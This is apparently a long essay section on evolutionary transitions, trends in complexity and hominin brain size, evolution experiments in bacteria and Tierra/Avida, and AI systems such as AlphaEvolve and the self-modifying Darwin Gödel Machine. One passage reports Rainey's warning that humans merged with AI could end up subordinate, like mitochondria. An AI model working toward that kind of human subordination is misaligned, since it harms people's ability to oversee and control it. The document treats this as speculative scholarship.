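The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry started from particular events instead of a general law. In 1995 they proposed a sequence of eight major transitions: the enclosure of replicating molecules in compartments, chromosomes, the genetic code, cells with a nucleus, sex, multicellular bodies, insect colonies and human language.

The origin of chromosomes shows how a transition can change what evolves later without being caused by that later benefit. When genes sit on one chromosome, a cell copies them together, which reduces conflict between them. Barron, Halina and Klein (2023) explain in *Transitions in cognitive evolution* that selection could have favored chromosomes for these immediate benefits. Only afterward could organisms evolve networks of genes that were not possible with separate replicating molecules.

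Barron and colleagues apply the same reasoning to nervous systems. They propose five transitions, each a change in how information flows through an animal:

| Type of nervous system | Example | How information flows | What it made possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralized | Hydra | Through local links, with no brain | Fast coordination of a larger body |
| Centralized | Flatworm | From the senses, through a brain, to the body | Learning that combines several senses |
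| Recurrent | Honeybee | Back from later steps to earlier ones | Linking events separated in time |
| Laminated | Birds and mammals | Through several interacting loops at once | Detailed prediction of an action's results |
| Reflective | Humans | Along paths that the brain itself can represent and change | New methods for new tasks, and efficient use of language |

They suggest that saving energy and other resources drove these changes. Sending a signal through the same circuit several times, for example, takes less tissue than a long chain of separate circuits. Such a transition might have introduced a new mechanism without giving animals new abilities at first, with those evolving only later. The account is necessarily speculative because brains rarely fossilize.

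Barron and colleagues call their transitions "cumulative but not progressive". The order matters because feedback loops are useful only where a centralized system already exists, but a later type of brain is not better in general. A nematode worm survives damage that would cripple a more complex animal, and honeybees find their way around after a few short learning flights. Barron and colleagues picture a branching tree without humans at the top and do not regard the transitions as inevitable.

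Each step in a sequence can depend on the one before without the sequence being inevitable. Suppose human-like intelligence requires five steps in a fixed order, and a planet that has completed the earlier steps has a one in ten chance of completing the next while it remains habitable. Only one planet in 100,000 would then complete all five, but the inhabitants of every such planet would find the same sequence in their past. The order would give them a reason to doubt that the later steps could have happened without the earlier ones, but it would not give them a reason to expect a sixth step.

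### AI as a further transition

In *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of his Antikythera book *What Is Intelligence?*, Google AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas argues that AI is another major transition. He counts language, farming, cities and the Industrial Revolution among the earlier ones. During the Industrial Revolution, he argues, people came to depend on heat engines much as early complex cells came to depend on mitochondria, the former bacteria that supply their energy. He thinks transitions are coming faster because each produces better predictors, which learn better and so reach the next transition sooner. This is Kurzweil's feedback with learning as the mechanism. But Agüera y Arcas does not forecast a sudden threshold. He thinks general AI has already arrived and that further improvement, though perhaps exponential, will be a matter of degree.

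He uses electricity as an example of how dependent people have become. In 1924 only half of American households had it, and a weapon that destroyed electrical equipment across the country would not have been a catastrophe. Today such a weapon would cut off food and water and cause mass death.

In Agüera y Arcas's own summary of Maynard Smith and Szathmáry, units that once reproduced independently come to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. Depending on a technology doesn't meet that condition. City dwellers need power stations but can have children without copying one, and people can still reproduce without AI. Farming, electricity and AI therefore count as transitions only under a looser definition than the one that the origin of complex cells meets. Including them also makes the transitions seem to speed up, because they all fall within roughly the last 12,000 years.

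In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2026) applies the stricter definition and asks what would turn a human and an AI system into a single evolving individual. Such pairs would have to vary, reproduce as pairs and pass on their joint traits. Today's AI models, which companies retrain and update, could influence which people have more children, but that alone would not make the pairs reproduce. AI systems that reproduced and evolved independently might become lasting partners of humans, as bacteria once became partners of other cells. Parents might also hand AI systems down to their children. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) had imagined a society that requires people to carry AI devices and copies the algorithms on parents' devices to their children's.

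Rainey argues that an outside rule can start selection among groups before the groups can reproduce by themselves. In an experiment he reports, 60 small communities of bacteria began with equal numbers of a red strain and a faster-growing green strain. Every 48 hours the experimenters discarded half of the communities and used each of the others to start two new ones. Green had taken over every community after 35 rounds when they kept communities at random, but both strains persisted when they kept the communities closest to an even mixture.

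Such selection would be slow among human families. If an inherited pairing with AI gave families the same 10 percent advantage as the long-legged wolves had, it would take about 48 generations, or some 1,200 years, to spread from 1 percent of families to half. Companies could change much faster. Rainey suggests that if AI systems held a company's routines and training methods, copies of those systems could recruit new people and form similar companies, and competition would then select among these combinations of people and AI.

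Humans would not necessarily control the result. When two kinds of microbe merged to form the complex cell, one gave rise to the nucleus, while the other became the mitochondrion and lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that humans could end up in the mitochondrion's position. Like the warning by Szathmáry, Müller and Steels, this is an adaptation forecast. It depends on what selection acts on and does not require the combined individual to be more intelligent.

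### How growth shapes variation

In evolutionary developmental biology, or evo-devo, "development" means the growth of individual organisms, not a series of stages that life as a whole passes through. The field studies how this growth affects evolution. Its main lesson here is that growth processes affect which variants arise for selection to act on.

When a mutation lengthens a leg bone, the rest of the leg adjusts, so one mutation can be enough to produce a longer leg. Signals from the growing bone and skin guide the muscle cells into place. Nerve fibers grow out in large numbers, and those that fail to reach a muscle retract. Tissue that needs oxygen attracts blood vessels. If bone, muscles, nerves and vessels each needed a separate mutation, and each mutation had one chance in a million, all four would occur together in only one birth in a trillion trillion.

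Organisms can also reuse whole processes of growth. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, describes an experiment in which activating a gene called *Eyeless* in the wings of fruit flies produced eye-like structures there, with light-sensing cells. The flies could not see with these structures, but a small change in where one gene was active had started the growth of a complicated organ.

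Evo-devo helps explain how evolution can sometimes make large changes quickly and why some forms arise more easily than others. Selection still determines whether a new form spreads, and nothing in these processes favors intelligence in particular.

Erden argues that current AI lacks the advantages of biological growth. Most AI systems are neural networks, which are trained by adjusting large numbers of values, called weights, in small steps to reduce the average error. Erden compares this process with the Modern Synthesis, the twentieth-century theory that explained evolution through changes in gene frequencies and largely left growth out.

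The comparison points to two weaknesses in neural networks. When they train on a new task, they tend to lose what they learned before, unless their trainers include old examples. They also lack parts that engineers can easily separate and recombine. Erden and Faltings imagine two networks that each detect an object and then move toward it. Connecting one network's detector to the other's movement part would probably fail, because training has fitted each part to the rest of its own network. The detector's signal might, for instance, be half as strong as the other network's movement part requires.

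Erden concluded that existing AI had no path to the repeated self-improvement that a singularity would require. A new design would need reusable parts, switches to control them and the ability to grow new structure without damaging the old. Erden also thought that AI's reliance on existing data would become a serious barrier to expanding human knowledge.

Progress since then weakens the point about data. Lo and Zhao describe OpenAI agents that proposed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which had no known answer for them to learn from.

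Erden may still be right about forgetting inside a network. But AI systems can also store what they learn outside it, in notes and programs, and these agents built on one another's findings. This resembles the reuse that Erden wanted inside a network. However, the agents were working on a mathematical problem, not their own design, so they are not an example of the repeated self-improvement that Erden had in mind.

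### What a single history can support

The philosopher Karl Popper questioned whether anyone could discover the kind of law needed to forecast evolution's next stage. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that the evolution of life on Earth is a unique historical process, so scientists have no new cases on which to test a proposed law. Even careful observation of a single caterpillar, he wrote, would not help us predict that it will turn into a butterfly.

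Popper also argued that the future course of human history is unpredictable, at least where it depends on new knowledge. The growth of knowledge strongly affects history, and nobody can scientifically predict what people will come to know, because anyone who could state tomorrow's discovery in full today would already have made it. This argument applies directly to AI, whose progress depends on discoveries that nobody has made yet.

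But Popper accepted that trends exist. He objected to treating them as laws, because a trend continues only while the conditions behind it last. A forecaster who can identify those conditions and check whether they still hold can make a conditional forecast, even from a single history. In Kurzweil's model, for example, growth remains exponential only while each gain in knowledge speeds up research as much as the model assumes.

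Forecasters can sometimes predict the rate of progress without knowing the discoveries in advance. For decades, chipmakers planned for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years, although nobody could describe all the inventions this would take. The forecast depended on companies continuing to pay for research and on engineers still being able to make transistors smaller, and forecasters could watch for changes in both.

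## What fossils and living animals show about complexity and brains

Forecasters have to establish whether the rise of complexity was a driven trend or a passive one, as in Gould's random walk, before they use it to make the kind of conditional forecast Popper accepted. If a driven trend led to large brains, a lineage that already has a large brain is likely to evolve a larger one, whereas under a passive trend it is about as likely to lose brain tissue as to gain it.

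### Three tests for a driven trend

For a long time, the main evidence for rising complexity was a story from single cells through fish to humans. In *Metazoan Complexity and Evolution*, McShea (1996) asked biologists to count kinds of parts and interactions instead, whether or not these do anything useful, so that by this measure a wrecked car can be as complex as a working one.

One way to test whether something is pushing a group toward greater complexity is to track its simplest members over time. If the group's minimum complexity rises as it diversifies, there is probably such a push. A stable minimum is inconclusive, because a weak push can leave some lineages near the minimum. The survival of simple bacteria therefore doesn't show whether there is a push.

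Biologists can also compare ancestors with their descendants to see whether complexity increases more often than it decreases. They use lineages well above the lower limit of complexity, because the limit prevents decreases in lineages close to it. If 60 out of 100 descendants were more complex than their ancestors, for example, chance alone would produce a result at least that high only about 3 percent of the time.

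The skewness test needs data from only one moment. Lineages that spread from a wall form a lopsided distribution, with most of them near the wall and a long tail of more complex ones. A subgroup far out in the tail is too far from the wall to be affected by it, so in a passive trend its members should be spread symmetrically around their own average. If the subgroup has a long upper tail of its own, it probably has a bias toward increase.

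These tests have given mixed results. McShea compared the backbones of ancestors and descendants about 30 million years apart in squirrels, ruminants, camels, whales and pangolins. According to Discover's *Onward and Upward?*, most comparisons showed no significant change, and decreases offset the few increases. Among arthropods, however, the minimum number of limb types rose for a time, which suggests a driven trend. *Driven progressive evolution of genome sequence complexity in Cyanobacteria* reports a driven trend in bacterial genomes as well.

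For animals as a whole, McShea found good evidence only of an early rise in the number of cell types. He knew of no reliable evidence that humans are especially complex. The human brain probably is, but so are the branching tentacles of some marine worms, and biologists have no common scale for comparing the two.

### Two studies of mammal backbones

Backbones suit these tests because researchers can count and compare their repeated parts. In *Stepwise shifts underlie evolutionary trends in morphological complexity*, Jones, Angielczyk and Pierce (2019) took 15 measurements of the vertebrae of 35 living land mammals and 15 extinct relatives of mammals. They scored each backbone's complexity by how much its vertebrae differed from one another.

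They then compared seven models of how complexity had evolved. In one it changed at random, and in another it rose steadily. In several others it tended toward a set value, and in some of these that value changed at particular points in the family tree. The steady rise fitted the data worst and the random walk second worst. The best-fitting model had two steps. The larger came with the cynodonts, a group of mammal relatives that appeared roughly 260 million years ago, and the smaller with the northern placental mammals, which include horses, dogs and primates.

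Jones and colleagues suggest that selection for stamina caused the steps. The early relatives of mammals probably used the same trunk muscles to run and breathe, as lizards do, which made it hard to do both at once. A muscular diaphragm removed this conflict, and regions of the backbone could then specialize. Living mammals with higher metabolic rates tend to have more complex backbones, but once the researchers allowed for shared ancestry, metabolic rate accounted for only about 13 percent of the variation.

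In *Divergent vertebral formulae shape the evolution of axial complexity in mammals*, Li, Brinkworth and colleagues (2023) used a simpler measure and a much larger sample of 1,136 living species. They counted the vertebrae in the neck, chest and lower back, and one of their indices gives high scores to species with similar numbers in each region. The southern long-nosed armadillo, with 7, 9 and 5 vertebrae, scores 0.97, while Hoffmann's two-toed sloth, with 6, 23 and 3, scores 0.69.

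Li and colleagues estimated ancestors' scores from those of living species and found that increases outnumbered decreases, as in a driven trend. In the skewness test, however, skew within subgroups accounted for only about 25 to 32 percent of the total, depending on the index. The team concluded that the trend was mainly passive but partly driven. The skewness result may be the safer of the two, because estimates of ancestors' scores made without fossils are least reliable when there is a trend.

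The choice of measure matters too. Whales are among the most complex mammals by Li and colleagues' counts, because many have nearly equal numbers of chest and lower-back vertebrae. Jones and colleagues left whales out, but note that whale vertebrae are highly uniform in shape. Still, both studies found that complexity changed at different rates in different branches of the family tree, and neither found a steady rise throughout.

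### Punctuated equilibrium

New species often appear abruptly in the rocks, which Darwin attributed to gaps in the fossil record. In 1972 the paleontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould argued that the pattern was largely real. According to their theory of punctuated equilibrium, most species change little for most of their existence, and most change happens in short periods when a small, isolated population splits off and becomes a new species. If the new species later spreads, its fossils turn up in other places with no intermediate forms below them.

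These periods are short only by geological standards. On much of the deep sea floor, sediment builds up by about a centimeter every thousand years, and burrowing animals mix the layers. A change that took 10,000 years might therefore occupy ten centimeters of blurred rock. For an animal that breeds every year, that is 10,000 generations, which is plenty of time for ordinary natural selection, so a sudden change in the fossil record is not evidence that offspring differed sharply from their parents.

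Ben-Dor and Barkai (2026), in *Through Time and Across Traits*, cite paleontologist Gene Hunt's analysis of 251 series of fossil measurements from 53 lineages. Change in a consistent direction best described only 5 percent of the series, and more sensitive methods later raised the figure to 13 percent. Hunt's explanation is that directional change is either rare or too brief to see, since most deposits cannot resolve anything shorter than about 10,000 years.

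Punctuated equilibrium claims that evolutionary change comes in bursts and that these bursts happen when species split. A lineage could also change in bursts without splitting. Researchers who study the human brain have often treated these two claims as one, which is partly why they have drawn opposite conclusions from many of the same skulls.

### Brain size in the human lineage

Hominins are humans and their extinct relatives since the split from the chimpanzee lineage. Some people treat the growth of hominin brains as a precedent for a sudden leap in AI, so it matters how sudden that growth was. Brains rarely fossilize, but braincase volume is a close substitute for brain size. The figures below come from *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023).

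| Hominin | Approximate age | Mean volume (milliliters) | Skulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9–3.0 million years | 446 | 4 |
| *Homo habilis* | 2.0–1.5 million years | 609 | 6 |
| *Homo ergaster* (Kenya) | 1.6 million years | 825 | 4 |
| *Homo erectus* (Java and China) | 1.3–0.1 million years | 959 | 15 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 600,000–200,000 years | 1,227 | 6 |
| *Homo naledi* | 300,000 years | 512 | 2 |
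| Neanderthals | 175,000–40,000 years | 1,415 | 25 |
| *Homo floresiensis* | 100,000 years | 426 | 1 |
| *Homo sapiens*, late Ice Age | Before 12,000 years ago | 1,499 | 29 |
| *Homo sapiens*, today | Present | 1,330 | Over 500 |

Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, combined 14 earlier studies into one series of 233 skulls covering 3.2 million years, without dividing the skulls into species. The line fitted to the series shows brain size rising from about 375 to about 1,410 milliliters.

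To find out whether the growth was steady, Gingerich calculated the rate of change between every pair of dates and examined how it depended on the time between them. If brains had grown steadily, the rate would be the same over any interval. In a random walk, it would be a tenth as high over an interval 100 times as long. In stasis, where size fluctuates around a fixed average, it would be a hundredth as high.

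Gingerich grouped the skulls into intervals of 100,000 years, which is roughly the precision of their dates, and found four phases. Brain size was stable from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, rose until 1.5 million, was stable again until 0.7 million, and then rose until about 10,000 years ago. The boundaries between phases are uncertain, in some cases by several hundred thousand years.

The result depends on the interval chosen. With intervals of 50,000 years, the two phases of growth look no different from random walks. With intervals of 200,000 years, they look directional again, but the stable phases look random. Fitting a single line through all the skulls makes the entire history look like steady growth. Since 100,000 years is about 4,000 human generations, even the version with four phases reveals little about what happened from one generation to the next.

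Gingerich estimated by extrapolation that brain size typically changed by 0.15 standard deviations per generation, almost exactly the median that biologists have recorded in living populations. If every change had been an increase, the full growth would have taken about 87 generations, or 2,200 years. His estimate of the typical change drops to 0.009 standard deviations when he groups the skulls into 100,000-year intervals, but even at that rate the growth would have taken less than 40,000 years. Selection could therefore have produced a large increase too quickly for most fossil series to record. Over the whole 3.2 million years, most of the increases and decreases must have canceled out.

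### How grouping fossils into species changes the answer

In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) divided 285 fossil skulls into species and adjusted for body size, because larger species tend to have larger brains. They then split each skull's date into the average date for its species and the number of years before or after that average that the individual lived.

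Püschel and colleagues found no significant relationship between a species' relative brain size and its average date, but within species, later individuals tended to have larger brains than earlier ones. This growth was faster in more recent species, and fastest in Neanderthals. The number of times a lineage had split made no significant difference. The researchers concluded that brains grew gradually within species, contrary to punctuated equilibrium. In their models, the gains persisted from one species to the next because body size also increased when new species arose.

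The data have large gaps. Of the 285 skulls, 184 had no matching estimate of body mass, so the researchers drew one at random from the range for similar specimens. The main result held when they repeated the analysis 1,000 times with different body masses, dates, family trees and, where experts disagree, species labels.

Tattersall and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite, that most increases in brain size came with new species. They see no consistent growth in Africa between about 2 million and 900,000 years ago, and then a leap when *Homo heidelbergensis* appeared about 600,000 years ago. They also think that the fossils include more species than researchers recognize.

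Skulls from Java show that how much brains grew within a species can depend on how researchers classify the fossils. The oldest skulls, from Sangiran, have an average braincase volume of 917 milliliters. Later ones from Sambungmacan average 986, and the much younger ones from Ngandong average 1,148. If all three groups are *Homo erectus*, the entire rise of 231 milliliters took place within one species. If the Ngandong people were a separate species, as some researchers believe, only 69 milliliters of the rise, or 30 percent, took place within *Homo erectus*.

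Ben-Dor and Barkai cite an analysis by Du and colleagues that measured this effect for hominins in general. Between 64 and 88 percent of the growth occurred within lineages, depending on how many species the researchers recognized. Together with the repeated runs by Püschel and colleagues, this makes growth within species the better-supported view. But neither analysis can rule out that some of this growth came from one unrecognized species replacing another.

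*Homo naledi* and *Homo floresiensis* don't fit a general rise in brain size. *Homo naledi* lived in southern Africa about 300,000 years ago, and *Homo floresiensis* lived on the Indonesian island of Flores about 100,000 years ago. Both had brains about the size of an australopithecine's. Gingerich left them out of his analysis because they did not belong to the lineage leading to modern humans, and he notes that they show other paths were possible. A study that includes only the ancestors of large-brained people will show more consistent growth than there was among hominins as a whole.

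However, brains grew in parallel in at least three lineages: *Homo erectus* in eastern Asia, the ancestors of Neanderthals, and our own ancestors in Africa. A driven trend would produce this pattern, but the three were close relatives with similar bodies and ways of life, so they faced similar selection pressures for larger brains.

### Why the growth continued

A larger brain continuously uses more energy. If it brought a fixed benefit, brain size would stop increasing once the disadvantage of using more energy outweighed the gain. Ben-Dor and Barkai therefore distinguish explanations based on a threshold from those based on a gradient. A threshold is a single change in conditions, such as the spread of open grassland in Africa. Hominins would have adapted to the grassland and then stopped changing.

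A gradient is a problem that grows because of the response to it. In the social brain hypothesis, for example, larger brains let animals keep track of more companions, so groups grow and each member has even more companions to track. Ben-Dor and Barkai prefer a gradient based on hunting, in which people killed off the largest prey and later generations had to live on smaller animals, which required better tools and more skill.

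A weak but persistent push of this kind would look erratic over short periods. Suppose it adds 1 unit to brain size at each step, while chance adds or subtracts about 10. After 25 steps, the push adds 25 units, but chance typically moves the total up or down by about 50. After 2,500 steps, the push adds 2,500 units and chance typically moves the total by only about 500. This fits Gingerich's finding that growth looks more directional over longer intervals.

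It does not explain why brain size then stayed level for 800,000 years. A continuous gradient should have kept brains growing, so something must have interrupted or balanced it. Gingerich found no simple match between his phases and changes in climate, other animals or hominin behavior.

A feedback might also make growth accelerate. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* (Miller, Barton and Nunn, 2019) compared nine kinds of hominin with other primates and found that a model of accelerating growth fitted best. That model fitted only slightly better than one with acceleration but no consistent direction, and nine is a small sample. But the result agrees with the faster growth that Püschel and colleagues found in later species.

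### What brain volume leaves out

Brain volume means little unless it is compared with body size. Miller and colleagues estimated that a typical primate of human body mass would have a brain of about 438 milliliters. The figure they used for humans was 1,478 milliliters, which is 238 percent larger. An earlier study put the difference at only 10 percent, but it included humans in the data used to calculate the expected size and did not account for how closely the species were related.

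Volume also doesn't show how a brain is organized. Miller and colleagues found that the human neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, is about as large as one would expect from the size of the rest of the brain. This contradicts the common assumption that humans owe their intelligence to an unusually large neocortex. Brains of similar size can have very different numbers of neurons. A raven's brain weighs only about 14 grams but has roughly 2 billion neurons, packed much more tightly than in a monkey's brain.

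Hominins' abilities did not always change with brain size. They were making stone tools more than 2.6 million years ago, during Gingerich's first stable phase. Since the late Ice Age, the average human brain has shrunk by about 11 percent, while people have invented farming, writing and science. Tattersall and colleagues suggest that thinking in symbols needs less brain tissue than the older, more intuitive way of thinking. This is speculative, because we can't tell from skulls how people thought. But people clearly gained abilities by accumulating knowledge and passing it on, which a graph of brain volume would not show.

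### Intelligence in separate lineages

Hominins are a single branch of the tree of life, so biologists look for convergent evolution in other branches to find out whether intelligence tends to evolve. Chimpanzees and orangutans make tools, but they are too closely related to humans to be good independent evidence.

Corvids, the family of crows and jays, and octopuses are evidence that intelligence evolved more than once. The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived about 320 million years ago and probably had a small, simple brain. Yet New Caledonian crows make hooked tools to pull insects out of wood, and scrub jays that have stolen food from others will move their own food if another bird saw them hide it. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived more than 500 million years ago and had at most a very simple brain. Octopuses now have about 500 million neurons, more than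 half of them in their arms, and can open jars and solve mazes.

Studies published in 2025 examined how independently the brains of birds and mammals evolved. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues, in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, compared developing chicks, geckos and mice. Birds and mammals have similar circuits for processing what they see and hear, but the neurons in these circuits form at different times and in different regions of the embryo's brain. That suggests the circuits evolved separately. Zaremba and colleagues compared gene activity in individual brain cells. Birds and mammals shared most types of inhibitory neuron, which quiet other neurons, but many types of excitatory neuron had diverged. Advanced brains seem to have evolved separately in birds and mammals, but partly from the same inherited components.

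The paleontologist Simon Conway Morris argued in *Life's Solution* (2003) that convergence is so common that something like human intelligence was almost bound to evolve. Gould had argued in *Wonderful Life* (1989) that if the history of life started again from the Cambrian, small accidents would send it down a different path, and humans would almost certainly not appear.

The evidence from crows and octopuses partly supports Conway Morris. It suggests that once animals have neurons and lead active lives, some are likely to become good at solving problems. It doesn't show how likely neurons were to evolve, since all these animals probably inherited them from a common ancestor. It also doesn't show that problem-solving tends to lead to technology. Most octopuses live only a year or two and die soon after breeding, so they cannot teach their young. Crows live longer and learn from one another,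 but they have to make their tools with a beak.

Technological civilization has arisen only once. The astronomer Charles Lineweaver points out that Australia, South America and Madagascar were isolated for tens of millions of years, yet none produced a species with humanlike intelligence. These partial reruns of evolution are evidence against the idea that such intelligence is a common outcome.

Fossils and living animals don't show that civilization is rare over longer periods, however. *Homo sapiens* spread from Africa to every continent except Antarctica in less than 100,000 years, which left other animals little time to develop a civilization. The first species to build one may usually prevent a second, so civilization could arise only once on a planet whether or not it was likely. Anyone who asks how often civilization arises also lives on a planet where it has arisen at least once.

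## Evolution under test in bacteria, programs and AI systems

Experimenters can repeat evolution on a small scale, although nobody can restart the history of life to see whether intelligence would appear again. Bacteria and computer programs reproduce quickly enough for thousands of generations to fit in one experiment. Experimenters can keep copies of the ancestors and start again from any of them.

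### Twelve populations of bacteria

In 1988 the American biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from almost identical cells. Every day, researchers move 1 percent of each population to a fresh flask with a little glucose, and the bacteria multiply a hundredfold before the glucose runs out. That takes about 6.6 doublings, so the populations go through roughly 2,400 generations a year. Every 500 generations the researchers freeze a sample, which they can later revive.

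To measure fitness, they revive some ancestors and grow them in the same flask as their descendants. A relative fitness of 1.7 means that the descendants double 1.7 times in the time the ancestors take to double once. In 2013 Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski reported that average fitness had reached about 1.7 after 50,000 generations and was still rising. A curve with a ceiling fitted the data less well than one that rises ever more slowly but never stops:

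w = (1 + bt)ᵃ,

where w is fitness, t is the number of generations, b is about 0.005 and a is about 0.095. On this curve, fitness rises by about 0.45 in the first 10,000 generations but by only about 0.035 between generations 40,000 and 50,000. One reason is that a helpful mutation adds less to bacteria that already grow fast. Another is that these bacteria don't exchange genes, so helpful mutations in different cells compete instead of combining.

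The conditions in the flask determined the direction of this progress. All twelve populations became better at growing on glucose, but within 2,000 generations all twelve had lost the ability to grow on another sugar, ribose.

One population underwent a much larger change. The liquid in the flasks had always contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't take in when oxygen is present. After about 31,000 generations, some cells in this population began to feed on it, and the population later grew to several times its former size. An accidental duplication had placed a copy of a gene for taking in citrate next to a genetic switch that works in oxygen. None of the other eleven populations gained this ability in the first 70,000 generations.

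Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski used the frozen samples to test whether this was a rare accident that could have happened at any time or earlier mutations had made it more likely. They revived bacteria from different points in the population's history and let them evolve again. No citrate users appeared among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells descended from samples of the first 15,000 generations. Bacteria from later samples evolved the ability again several times, though still rarely. At least one of the mutations that made it more likely must therefore have arisen by about generation 20,000. Cell counts alone would have shown only a sudden jump more than 10,000 generations later.

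These replays support Gould's view that later evolution can depend on earlier accidents. But conditions also affect how rare a step is. In 2016 a team led by Scott Minnich at the University of Idaho grew *E. coli* in conditions that favored citrate use much more strongly, and the ability evolved within about 100 generations.

### Programs that copy themselves

In 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray wrote a program of 80 instructions that only copied itself, and ran it in a simulated computer called Tierra. When copies filled the memory, a routine called the reaper removed old and faulty programs to make room. Random errors changed some instructions. Ray set no goal, so a program spread if it made many copies before the reaper removed it.

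A shorter program takes less time to copy, so shorter programs spread. The shortest that could still copy itself without help had 22 instructions. Some programs with only 45 instructions had lost the part that does the copying and became parasites, using the copying instructions of neighboring programs. Some hosts then evolved resistance, and other programs evolved to take over the parasites' processing time and use it to copy themselves. Boudry notes that such digital evolution closely resembles biology, with its parasites, arms races and deception.

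Some programs became more intricate, copying three instructions on each pass through the copying routine instead of one, which saved time. But solving a problem benefited a program in Tierra only if it helped the program get copied. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), researchers in artificial life hoped to reproduce the unlimited novelty of biological evolution, a goal they call open-endedness. Tierra's programs, however, remained efficient copiers and parasites.

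Avida, a later system, can reward programs for other abilities. In 2003 Lenski, Charles Ofria, Robert Pennock and Christoph Adami used it to study how random mutation and selection could produce a complex function called EQU, which compares two strings of binary digits and marks the positions where they match. To perform EQU, a program has to apply Avida's only logical operation at least five times in the right arrangement.

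The researchers rewarded EQU and eight simpler functions with extra processing time, which let a program copy itself faster. The simplest functions doubled a program's speed, and EQU multiplied it by 32. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. In another 50 populations, only EQU earned a reward, and it evolved in none of them.

The first programs to perform EQU differed from their parents by only one or two mutations, but they depended on many earlier ones. Populations reached EQU by different routes, and no single simpler function was essential. In some lineages, a necessary mutation had lowered fitness when it first appeared.

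Both systems had copying, random mutation and competition, but only Avida had a series of rewards leading toward a complex function. Its success shows that random mutation can build such a function if the environment rewards enough of the simpler steps. But the experimenters chose Avida's rewards, so the result doesn't show how often natural environments reward steps toward intelligence.

### Language models in place of random mutation

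Most random changes to a program damage it. Engineers can now get their variants from a large language model instead, an AI system trained on text and code that can write a modified program on request. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a system that does this. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, explain how it works:

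1. A person supplies a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs a program and gives it a score.
2. AlphaEvolve selects some of the best-scoring programs so far.
3. A language model reads these programs, together with any advice from the user, and writes modified versions.
4. The evaluator scores the new versions, and AlphaEvolve returns to step 2.

In mathematics, Georgiev and colleagues mostly evolved programs that search for a solution instead of evolving the solution itself. If the task is to pack shapes into a small space, for example, each program might get 100 seconds to improve on the best arrangement so far, and its score is the quality of the arrangement it finds. One slow request to the language model can therefore start millions of quick trials. Broad searches may do best early in a run, and fine adjustments later.

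One of AlphaEvolve's first results was a method for multiplying two four-by-four matrices, or tables of numbers. The method taught in school uses 64 multiplications, and one that Volker Strassen published in 1969 uses 49. AlphaEvolve found one that uses 48 when the entries are complex numbers. Google DeepMind also tried the system on more than 50 open mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75 percent of them and improved on it in 20 percent.

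AlphaEvolve has also improved the technology it runs on. It found a better way of assigning jobs to machines, which recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing power worldwide. It also made one calculation 23 percent faster, which cut the training time of Gemini, the language model behind AlphaEvolve, by 1 percent. This is a weak form of the feedback that Kurzweil described. A 1 percent saving lets Google train about 101 models in the time that 100 used to take.

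Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system took two days to find better rules for managing temporary computer storage, while earlier work had taken people months. On a problem in running power grids, it raised the share of cases in which an AI model found a workable solution from 14 percent to over 88 percent. AlphaEvolve became generally available to Google's cloud customers in July 2026, according to an updated announcement by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025). *CodeEvolve* (2025), one of the open-source systems of the same kind, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks.

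People still decide what counts as success. Georgiev and colleagues usually set up a mathematical problem in a few hours or less, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. This difference makes sense because a mathematical problem often comes with an exact measure of success, while scientists may not discover what they left out until they see the results.

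### A program that modifies itself

AlphaEvolve does not change its own improvement procedure, but the Darwin Gödel Machine applies a similar cycle to the program that makes the changes. Its name refers to the Gödel machine, computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested each change instead.

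The system starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. This first agent has only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, the system chooses a parent from an archive of agents. Agents with high scores or few offspring are more likely to be chosen, but every agent has some chance. The parent examines records of its own performance, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code. The system then scores the new agent on a set of programming tasks. A new agent that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

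Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems in Python software, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages. The language model inside the agents did not change, so the gains came from better editing tools and working methods, such as making several attempts at a task and choosing the best one. The gains also carried over to other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the researchers had not used during the run, the original agent scored 19 percent and the evolved agent 59.5 percent.

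Zhang and colleagues ran two comparisons to find out what had caused the improvement. In one, the original agent made all the changes, so the ability to make changes could not improve, and progress soon slowed. In the other, the system kept only the latest working agent, and a bad change made later improvements harder. On SWE-bench, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents, so the changes that produced them resembled the temporarily harmful mutations in Avida.

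The first comparison is evidence that evolvability can build on itself, at least for a while, because a better coding agent was also better at rewriting coding agents. But 80 rounds are too few to show whether the gains would continue or slow down as they did in Lenski's bacteria, and Zhang and colleagues leave this question open. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and the fixed language model limited what the agents could do.

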